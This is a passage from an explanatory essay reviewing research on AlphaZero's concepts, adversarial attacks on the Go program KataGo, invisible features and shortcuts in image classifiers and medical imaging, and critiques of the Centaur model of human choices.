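Many human concepts did appear in AlphaZero. Many of the probes did poorly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly. Their accuracy rose through the early layers and typically levelled off around the tenth of twenty. The team also estimated how much each type of piece contributed to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position, and by 128,000 steps the values had settled close to those beginners learn from books. The number and type of pieces mattered first, while mobility and king safety became important later. Kramnik saw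 much the same order in games between versions from different stages of training. The version from 16,000 steps valued pieces only crudely, and the one from 32,000 steps valued them well but underestimated attacks on its king.

This is fairly good evidence for McCarthy's view that a task can push people and machines towards the same ideas. But a probe can show only that information is present, not that the network uses it to choose a move. The match with human concepts also weakens in some places as the program improves. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's score for material (the pieces each side has) became harder to read from AlphaZero's later layers, and its measure of threats also fit AlphaZero less well. Most of the patterns that McGrath and colleagues extracted from the later layers by other means remain unexplained.

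AlphaZero's first moves also became less varied as it learned, whereas those in recorded human games became more varied over the centuries. Chess has twenty possible first moves, and the untrained network gave them all about the same probability, which is 4.32 bits of uncertainty. After a million training steps, this had fallen to 2.86 bits, about as much variety as an even choice among seven moves. In human games recorded between 1400 and 1800, nearly everyone opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares (0.33 bits). By the end of the twentieth century, top players had widened their repertoire to 1.87 bits. The comparison is rough, because the human records come mostly from good players, whereas AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

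Separate training runs of AlphaZero produced networks that favoured different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known chess opening, experts consider two of Black's replies equally good, a knight move and a pawn move. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two networks gave the knight move a probability of around 90 per cent, and the other two gave the pawn move more than 85 per cent. Someone who knew the design and training method completely could not have predicted which reply a given network would favour.

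### Plans that grandmasters had to learn

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looks for knowledge that the program has and people lack. It cites move 37 as the best-known example.

AlphaZero's search records the line of play it rated highest and others it rated lower. Schut and colleagues looked for combinations of activations that scored higher throughout the top-rated line than in the others. Each such combination is a candidate concept, something that the program's plan tends to increase. The researchers also looked for concepts that a plan tends to avoid.

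Most of the candidate concepts were familiar or useless, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second filter tested whether a concept was new, by checking whether it could be reconstructed more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

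They then taught some of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, without explaining the concepts in words. Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
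| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then drew it back to the same square. The extra move matters a few moves later, when White gives up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop. White stands better because the pawn's advance has exposed the black king, and would be lost without it. Human players already knew each element of the plan, but the combination was new. A grandmaster who tried to solve puzzles of this kind called the idea useful but "not natural".

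The study gives stronger evidence that people can follow AlphaZero's plans once they see them than that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. It had only four participants and no comparison group that practised on other puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, although top players do that anyway. Answers also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's.

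AlphaZero's chess ideas may differ from ours for two reasons. First, it gives less weight to the number and value of its pieces and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. Second, its training rewards the best possible play, whereas a human player also exploits an opponent's tiredness or shortage of time.

### How professional Go changed

Lee Sedol said that AlphaGo "made me question human creativity". In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied how the play of professionals in general had changed, using more than 5.8 million of their moves from 1950 to 2021. They judged the moves with KataGo, a publicly available program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and is far stronger than any person. For each position, they compared the chance of winning after the human's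 move with the chance after KataGo's choice.

By this measure, the quality of play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and other superhuman programs appeared. Shin and colleagues also found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in their data had played before. This move should come later as the number of past games grows, but after AlphaGo it came earlier. Novel moves also got better. Before AlphaGo, they scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than familiar ones, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.09 points.

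Memorising the machines' moves can't fully explain why professionals improved, because quality also rose among the 60 per cent of their moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It rose between moves 21 and 50 as well, although 99 per cent of games have left every known sequence by move 21. Replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would not have helped.

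A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes in those years, and Shin and colleagues had no record of who trained with a program or how much. KataGo may also favour players who have picked up the style of such programs. Even so, a sudden rise after 66 flat years is hard to attribute to anything other than the programs. People can evidently learn from a machine's results without using its procedure.

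### A weak strategy that beats KataGo

KataGo itself turned out to have a weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself, and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy can, but had no access to the network's weights.

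Their first adversary exploited the scoring. Under the rules KataGo was using, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if they are doomed. The adversary left some stones inside KataGo's territory, KataGo passed as though the game were over, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost on points. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games this way against KataGo without search. Training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The win looks like a technicality, because in an ordinary game the players would agree that the stones were dead. Wang and colleagues therefore barred KataGo from passing too early and trained a new adversary against the repaired program.

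The new adversary exploits a flaw in KataGo's play on the board. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds it. KataGo does not protect the ring in time, so the adversary captures it and wins. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 test games. With 4,096 trials per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 95.7 per cent of games.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the adversary loses even to amateurs. A person would not fall for the ring, because it takes no special insight to notice that an opponent is surrounding a large group of one's stones and to count the empty points left beside it. Kellin Pelrine, one of Wang's co-authors and a strong amateur, learned the attack and carried it out without a computer's help. The attack also works against other superhuman Go programs with no further training.

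Researchers had reasons to expect Go programs trained by self-play to be hard to exploit. Such a program always faces an opponent that is trying to beat it, and an idealised form of self-play provably leads to a strategy that nobody can exploit. Researchers had also argued that rock-paper-scissors cycles become rarer in games like Go as skill increases. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They knew it must have some weaknesses, since nobody can compute perfect play in a game with about 10¹⁷² positions, but its record against strong players did not reveal where they were.

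KataGo probably has this weakness because it trained against copies of itself. Building up a ring attack is a bad way to play against anyone who responds sensibly, so self-play was unlikely to produce such positions, and KataGo had little chance to learn from them. More search does not fully fix the problem. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games with 10 million trials per move, probably because every trial uses the same network to propose moves and evaluate positions, so the network can repeat the same misjudgement of a ring in a great many trials.

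Another program has the flaw too. Wang and colleagues describe separate work in which Timbers and others attacked a private replica of AlphaZero. They won 90 per cent of games when the replica played without search and 65 per cent when it used 800 trials per move.

### Training against the attack

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to the program's training. Tom Tseng, another of Wang's co-authors, and several colleagues tested the retrained program in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). They trained an existing adversary further against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The adversary learned a new form of the ring attack and won most of its games. In February 2024 the developer added positions from this attack as well. Tseng and his colleagues repeated the process, and the next adversary beat the May 2024 version with a larger, oblong ring.

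| Version of KataGo | Trials per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Barred from passing too early | none | 100% |
| Barred from passing too early | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Original | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained against attacks, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained against attacks, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The newer adversaries won less often than the original, which suggests that the extra training helped. The table does not test one attack against successive defences, though, because each of the last two rows has its own adversary. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* concludes that such training makes attacks harder to find but, at the scale KataGo's developer used, does not remove the weakness. The successful attacks differ mainly in the stones inside the ring, and a human player could easily deal with all of them. A person who understands why one ring is in danger will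 recognise the same danger in the next, whatever its shape. KataGo seems to have learned about the particular rings in its training but not enough about rings in general.

The weakness matters slightly for research that uses KataGo to measure play, as Shin and colleagues did. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a position using the program's forecasts of who will own each point on the board. As a check, it varies the search from 20 to 200 trials per evaluation and finds that the measure hardly changes. This guards against errors from too little search, but not against a misjudgement that persists after 10 million trials. Vulnerable rings are probably too rare in professional games to affect either study much.

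Researchers found the ring attack by training an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, not by watching KataGo win. The training took up to 14 per cent of the computing that had gone into KataGo. Methods that need less computing are appearing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, MADRID, which searches for situations where a trained player goes wrong, without first training an attacker. Once the first ring was known, it was also much easier to guess what would go wrong next. Tseng and his colleagues could start from an existing adversary and look for another ring, and they found one each time.

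## Image classifiers that decide on signals people cannot see

An image classifier is a network that assigns a picture to a category, such as "cat". It receives the picture as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel, and its training score depends only on how often it gives the right label. Training therefore doesn't favour patterns that a person would notice, and the network can use a faint pattern that tends to accompany the label "cat" as readily as it uses a cat's whiskers.

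A pattern can be invisible to people and still be very informative. Suppose every photograph has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 100. In photographs of cats, half of the pixels are on average 1 unit brighter than in photographs of dogs, and the other half are 1 unit darker. Nobody would see this, because the brightness of any one pixel varies by about 10 units between photographs. But a network can add up the first half and subtract the second. The total is on average 10,000 units higher for cats than for dogs, while its random variation is only about 10 × √10,000 = 1,000 if each pixel varies independently, so the total separates cats from dogs almost perfectly.

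It is also easy to disrupt. Shifting every pixel of a cat photograph by 1 unit against the pattern removes the whole difference, so the network labels the photograph "dog" even though it looks the same. Researchers call an input altered this way an *adversarial example*. Pixels in real photographs don't vary independently, so real patterns are messier than this one.

### Training on labels that look wrong

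In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples come from real patterns in the data. Researchers had mostly regarded them as flaws in networks. The paper defines a *feature* as any number computed from an image. Let y be +1 for one category and −1 for the other, and let f(x) be the feature's value for image x, scaled to average zero. The feature is *useful* if y·f(x) is positive on average, and *robust* if that average stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst possible small change to each image. The total in the example can be scaled so that cats score about +1 and dogs about −1. The average of y·f(x) is then about 1, but the worst one-unit change lowers it to −1, so the feature is useful but not robust.

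To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a target category.
3. They changed the pixels very slightly until the network assigned the photograph to the target category. To a person, the photograph looked the same.
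4. They replaced the photograph's label with the target, so that an obvious dog might now carry the label "cat".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these apparently mislabelled photographs alone.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They chose targets either at random or by a fixed rule that, for example, made "cat" the target for every dog. They also repeated the experiment on a selection from ImageNet, a much larger collection.

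| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. A person who learned from that training set would learn to call dogs "cat" and would get nearly every test photograph wrong, but the new network was right 43.7 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. It can only have learned from the tiny alterations, which must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the target category. If the alterations had only exploited accidents in the original network, a different network would have learned nothing about real cats from them.

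This also helps explain why an alteration made to fool one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the altered photographs. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these photographs, presumably because those designs pick up the same patterns as the original network.

In response, Gabriel Goh showed that, with random targets, a little of the accuracy could come from traces of visible features. Such traces cannot explain the result with the fixed rule, because there the visible features point to the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful, so some adversarial examples are just flaws. Ilyas and colleagues accepted both points.

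*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) raised a broader objection, that a useful feature should help under several kinds of training, including kinds that use no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. Li and colleagues made versions of CIFAR-10 that kept only robust or only non-robust features. With robust features, networks kept at least 79 per cent of the accuracy they reached on whole images under every kind of training, but with non-robust features they kept as little as 31 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to training on labels. They also found that networks trained on the "robust" images mostly failed against stronger attacks, which weakens another claim by Ilyas and colleagues, that removing non-robust features from the data produces a robust network.

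Their objection matters more for whether the invisible patterns should count as real than for whether classifiers use them. Classifiers are usually trained on labels, and with that training the patterns do help them classify images.

### Sex from the retina, race from an X-ray

In medicine, a classifier can be trained to predict something that doctors don't expect to find in the image. In 2018 Poplin and others trained a network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. According to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, the network estimated age to within 3.26 years on average and identified sex with an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.97. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen man gets a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman, so guessing gives 0.5.

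An AUC of 0.97 is different from 97 per cent accuracy, though later papers sometimes treat them as the same. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the finding. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) came close in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, with a network trained on 175,825 photographs. According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the network had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5 per cent. Its accuracy fell to 78.6 per cent on photographs from elsewhere.

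Predicting race drew more concern. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists widely believe is almost impossible to tell from an X-ray. The networks had AUCs between 0.94 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from the hospitals that supplied their training data, and between 0.96 and 0.98 on X-rays from other hospitals. To find out how the networks did this, the team tested possible clues separately and damaged the images.

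| What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Whole chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| The patient's diagnoses alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-ray without its brightest parts, such as bone | 0.94–0.96 |
| Chest X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |

The networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole image. They also succeeded on images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature that explained the networks' success.

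Both kinds of network are probably superhuman at these tasks, but the competition is weak, since clinicians have no training in either.

### Looking for the signal

For the retina, researchers first tried heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. The review of code-free methods reports that Korot's network relied on the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, while a network built by Munk and others relied on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A doctor who knows the region still does not know what about it differs between men and women. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* instead uses ordinary statistics to build an index of sex from measurable colours in the photograph. The index describes part of the difference in terms people understand, but it does not show that the networks use the same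 colours.

A network may also use a patient's age or sex to predict something else. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, trained networks on retinal images from 3,000 people in Qatar to predict measures such as blood pressure and hormone levels, and reported that age and sex affected the predictions. A network that appears to detect a hormone level may partly be detecting the patient's sex.

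Researchers studying X-rays have shifted their attention from the patient's body to how the hospital took the picture. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) could identify race using only a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey, with no anatomy involved. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) found that the visibility of the bones and the position of the collarbones were correlated with the prediction of race, and its expert panel suspected that part of this came from the direction of the X-ray beam.

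The X-ray beam usually passes from back to front through patients who can stand, but from front to back through those too ill to stand. The direction is therefore also a clue to illness. In *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, an analysis of 112,104 chest X-rays, front-to-back images had more than three times the odds of a recorded consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, compared with back-to-front images. A network could score higher at detecting disease by recognising how the patient was positioned.

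In 2024 William Lotter reported that such recording settings contribute heavily to the recognition of race, and *RadDiff* (2026) likewise attributes most of it to non-biological causes. Studies of the heart suggest the same. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks that predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos also worked at other hospitals. Networks that predicted race did not work well there, and apparently relied on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks could still identify race in magnetic resonance images after the heart was removed from them, because the networks used the body fat and image artefacts around it.

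This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete for chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues' networks also recognised race when all the images came from one type of equipment or one hospital location, which should have removed at least some differences in how the images were recorded.

A network that can learn to recognise race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained a network only on diseases and then used a probe, as in the AlphaZero study, to measure how well race could be predicted from its activations. The AUC was 0.64, far below what networks reach when trained to find race. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the probe's AUC from 0.62 to 0.59 on X-rays from another hospital and hardly affected diagnosis (0.742 before, 0.738 after).

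Diagnostic networks can treat groups differently while appearing equally good for all of them. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports tests of 117 networks that read chest X-rays. None of them showed a significant racial difference in AUC at either of two hospitals. But the rate of false alarms differed significantly by race for 107 of the networks at one hospital and 54 at the other. This is possible because a group's AUC depends only on how a network ranks patients within that group. If healthy patients in one group tend to get higher scores, a single cut-off for everyone produces more false alarms among them.

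### Teaching networks which things are alike

The representations inside vision networks partly resemble those in the human brain. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) found that networks with very different designs and training share a small core of representations, and that this core most resembles human brain activity. That supports McCarthy's view that a task can lead people and machines to similar methods. *MAME* compared which changes to an image people and networks notice, and found that they agree better on complex features than on the simplest ones.

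Image classifiers also group things differently from the way people do. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) gives the example of a network that represented lizards much like some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background. The researchers tried to correct this with a game in which a player sees three pictures and picks the odd one out.

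The researchers fitted a "teacher" to a modest set of human choices about trios of images. They stretched and rotated an existing network's representations until images that people judged similar lay close together, and they also fitted the teacher to reproduce how divided people were over each trio. They then used it to simulate human choices for a very large number of new trios from ImageNet, and trained other networks to match the results while keeping their weights close to the original ones. The teacher simulates people's choices, not the steps by which they make them, but training on its output does reshape the other networks' internal representations.

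Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the result against new judgements from 473 people. On trios from very different categories, the original networks matched the majority's choice between 36 and 57 per cent of the time, where guessing would match it 33 per cent of the time. After the training, they matched it 66 to 69 per cent of the time. Individual people matched the majority of the other participants only 62 per cent of the time, less often than the trained networks, because one person's choice is less steady than a majority's. On fine distinctions within a category, the gains were smaller and the networks remained below the human figure of 66 per cent. The networks also became more uncertain about the trios that people took longer to judge.

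The retrained networks generally classified unfamiliar pictures more accurately. When the researchers gave them only one labelled example of each category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. It rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a collection of natural photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them. These photographs were not secretly altered, so the gain doesn't establish that the networks have stopped using invisible patterns. People's judgements also wouldn't help much with an X-ray if no person can see the useful signal. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that human judgement has its own flaws, and that copying it perfectly may not be desirable.

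### When the scanner changes

A hospital can measure a classifier's accuracy on its own patients without knowing what the answers depend on. This has already misled developers. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 or pneumonia but had learned to recognise the institution each X-ray came from. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists other known shortcuts, including the make of a scanner, surgical marks on the skin and chest drains. Doctors insert a drain after finding the problem, so a network that relies on drains will do well on past records but may miss the patients who most need a diagnosis.

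A scanner's faint imprint is harder to find than a drain, which a person can spot once somebody thinks to look. Replacing the scanner could alter the classifier's decisions even though the new images look normal to staff. This is an inference from the shortcuts that researchers have found; they have not measured it by following one hospital through a change of scanner. The nearest evidence is that Korot's network lost accuracy on outside photographs, and that Gichoya and colleagues saw a similar drop when they tested their networks on digitised X-rays.

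As with KataGo, we cannot tell from a classifier's good record under familiar conditions where it will fail. This is a practical problem because there are so many such systems. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology. The researchers advise hospitals to train models on their own data if they have enough. That should help with current patients, but it could also make the model more dependent on the hospital's current equipment. A hospital can limit the risk by retesting the classifier whenever it changes a machine or a procedure, and by counting false alarms and missed cases separately for each group of patients.

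## Centaur: a language model trained to reproduce human choices

The "teacher" in Muttenthaler and colleagues' study simulated one kind of human choice, picking the odd one out of three pictures. Centaur, a language model, extends the idea to almost any decision that a psychologist can describe in words. Binz, Akata and colleagues presented it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, July 2025). Psychologists usually need a separate model for each kind of decision. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between gambles but not how they learn or plan. Binz and colleagues hope that a single model of all these decisions can lead to a unified theory of the mind. Centaur is probably the strongest recent attempt to simulate human thinking with AI.

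### Ten million choices

Binz and colleagues rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text and called the collection Psych-101. It records 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. In one experiment, the participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, and the text gives each key press and the points it earned. In others, people choose between lotteries, forecast the weather from tarot cards, or watch a stream of letters and press a key whenever one matches the letter two places earlier.

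The researchers then *fine-tuned* Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with about 70 billion weights. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a narrower collection of text. They left Llama's own weights unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original total. The training score counted only the tokens that recorded a participant's choice. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics chip.

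This is training by imitation, so nothing in it rewards the steps by which people chose.

### Predicting new people and new tasks

The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10 per cent. Before each choice, Centaur received the instructions and everything the person had done so far, and gave every option a probability. Its score was −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the option the person chose. A probability of 80 per cent scores 0.22, an even guess between two options scores 0.69, and a probability of 10 per cent scores 2.30, so a lower score means a better prediction.

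| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

An average of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of about 64 per cent for the choice the person made, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. The improvement is modest but consistent, since Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

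The lower rows of the table show how well Centaur predicts choices in tasks that were not in its training data. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but left the task otherwise unchanged. The game with three slot machines was also new, although Psych-101 contained games with two machines and with more than three. Centaur's large lead in that game overstates its ability, because the specialised model adapted poorly to the extra machine. Psych-101 contained no logical reasoning questions. On these, Centaur typically gave the person's answer a probability of only 19 per cent, compared with Llama's 15 per cent, so fine-tuning helped but neither model predicted the answers closely.

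In all these tests, Centaur could see the person's earlier choices. For a harder test, the researchers had it play whole sessions in which it saw its own earlier choices instead. In a slot-machine game it averaged 54.12 points, close to the human average of 52.78, and it explored the machine it knew less about roughly as much as people did.

Another of these solo tests, the *two-step task*, is designed to reveal how players decide. A player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other one. There, the player asks one of two aliens for treasure. Suppose the first spaceship flies to the second one's planet, and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever led to a reward will pick the first spaceship again, while one who considers where each spaceship usually goes will pick the second. Some people consistently use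 one of these strategies and others mix them, and Centaur's simulated players showed the same variety.

Centaur also shared a human limitation, as a simulation of people should. In a study of economic games, it predicted human players' responses with 64 per cent accuracy but artificial players' responses with only 35 per cent, and the people in the original study had also predicted human players better. The 64 per cent figure comes from this one test, though news reports sometimes quote it as Centaur's accuracy across all its experiments.

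### Memory without human limits

Psychologists soon looked for conditions in which Centaur stops behaving like a person. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found its short-term memory and reaction times considerably different from people's. Most people can repeat only about seven digits after hearing them once, so a simulation of the mind that remembers many more is inaccurate. A language model has no comparable reason to forget, because it can draw on any part of the list in its input.

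Psych-101 included digit-recall experiments, and Centaur predicted people's responses in them better than the specialised model did. Centaur can therefore reproduce human performance on a familiar memory test without having a memory like ours.

The finding about reaction times is compatible with another of Binz and colleagues' results, because Centaur's uncertainty about a choice can help predict how long people take to make it even if Centaur has no human-like reaction time of its own. People usually take longer to respond when they are less certain which option to pick. The researchers fitted equations to nearly four million human response times and found that Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87 per cent of the variation, compared with 75 per cent for Llama's. Part of each figure comes from the fitting itself, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure alone.

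*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur is not bound by the most basic limits on human cognition and therefore behaves implausibly when researchers make simple changes to an experiment or give absurd instructions. It adds that even a model without this fault might explain nothing, because predicting behavior is not the same as explaining it.

### Telling Centaur always to press J

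Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur makes use of the instructions at all. The two researchers, from Zhejiang University, took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and altered the text in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of what happened in each round.
- They deleted everything except the participant's choices, leaving only a string of key presses.
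- They replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time, whatever else the text contained.

Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced. When given only the key presses, it predicted better than they did on two tasks. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat a choice or to alternate. However, it predicted significantly better with the original text in every comparison, so the text beyond the key presses made some difference.

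In the published experiment, the instruction concerned the letter J, and Liu and Ding measured how well Centaur predicted people's answers, which were often wrong. Press accounts describe the experiment differently. According to a press release carried in Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Illusion*, the researchers told Centaur "Please choose option A" and it kept picking the correct answers.

The order to press J is weaker evidence than it seems, because the record below it still showed a participant pressing other keys. A psychologist reading this record would probably conclude that the participant was ignoring the order, and would predict the next choice from the earlier ones. Centaur's training rewarded this kind of prediction, so it might disregard the order even if it could understand it.

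The result with key presses alone is harder to dismiss, because that text contained no task to understand. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu reached a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They separated the task description from the history of choices, and found that Centaur could beat specialised models when it wasn't given the description, but did worse than those models on some other tasks when it wasn't given the history.

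The Centaur team does not seem to have published a reply. Live Science asked for one for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received none when the article went to press. The article also quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study. He thought Liu and Ding had not refuted the broader programme, since they tested only four tasks and Centaur still did best with the full text, but that they had done enough "to shift the burden of proof".

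### Same choices, different procedures

An invented game shows how a model can predict choices well without sharing the procedure behind them. A player has two slot machines, B and C. She tries C and gets 1 point, then tries B and gets 5. From then on she picks the machine whose latest payoff was higher. Another procedure ignores the points and repeats the last choice. B pays 5 every time for the first hundred rounds, but pays nothing in round 101.

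| Round | Latest payoff from B | Latest payoff from C | Compare payoffs | Repeat the last key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 | B | B |
| 4 to 101 | 5 | 1 | B | B |
| 102 | 0 | 1 | C | B |

The two procedures would agree every time in a test that stopped at round 101. A longer test might not help much if it supplied the player's real choices after each round. The rival procedure would wrongly predict B in round 102, but by round 103 the record would include the player's choice of C, and its predictions would be right again. If it made its own choices instead, it would keep pressing B indefinitely. It could not make a first choice without a record.

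Centaur earned a human score in the slot-machine game without a person's choices to copy, which a program that only repeated keys could not have done. But part of its advantage probably comes from people's habit of repeating or alternating their choices, which would be little help in predicting someone's first decision in an unfamiliar situation. This habit is a real feature of human behaviour, so it is reasonable to use it for prediction. It is misleading only if someone treats a good prediction as evidence that Centaur weighed the options as the person did.

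Binz and colleagues' paper contains an example of two procedures that fit the same choices. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain the choices. One suggestion was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if the products tie, follow the most reliable expert. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule, so the researchers examined the choices that only Centaur predicted correctly. In these cases, people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings.

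The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the new formula scored 71.7 and Centaur 72.5, while the original rule had scored 181.7. A short formula fitted the choices as well as a network with 70 billion weights. At most one of them can closely resemble how the participants made their choices, and the scores don't show which. Centaur still helped the researchers find the choices that a better theory should be able to explain.

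### Does Centaur resemble the brain?

Brain recordings might show whether two mechanisms match when choices cannot. Binz and colleagues used brain scans of 94 people, each of whom had made 300 choices in the two-step task. They took Centaur's activations before each choice and after each outcome, and fitted weighted sums of them to the activity in each brain region. Centaur's activations predicted the scans better than Llama's did at every layer compared. With scans of five people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage was tiny and not statistically significant at any single layer.

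In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) doubt that such results indicate a shared mechanism. They point out that a model and a person doing the same task receive similar information in the same order, which could make their internal states correlate even if they use that information differently. They also showed that a language model can match the scans closely by a method that never examines its activations. This suggests that a high correlation with the brain is easier to obtain than it sounds, although the test was not a strict replication.

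Da Pelo and colleagues gave five other language models, none trained on Psych-101, an example of how the two-step task gives rewards. The models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is loose because the team had to estimate each model's probabilities by asking it the same question 150 times, whereas Binz and colleagues could read Centaur's directly. The team's test also covered 300 decisions, compared with 9,702 in the magic-carpet test.

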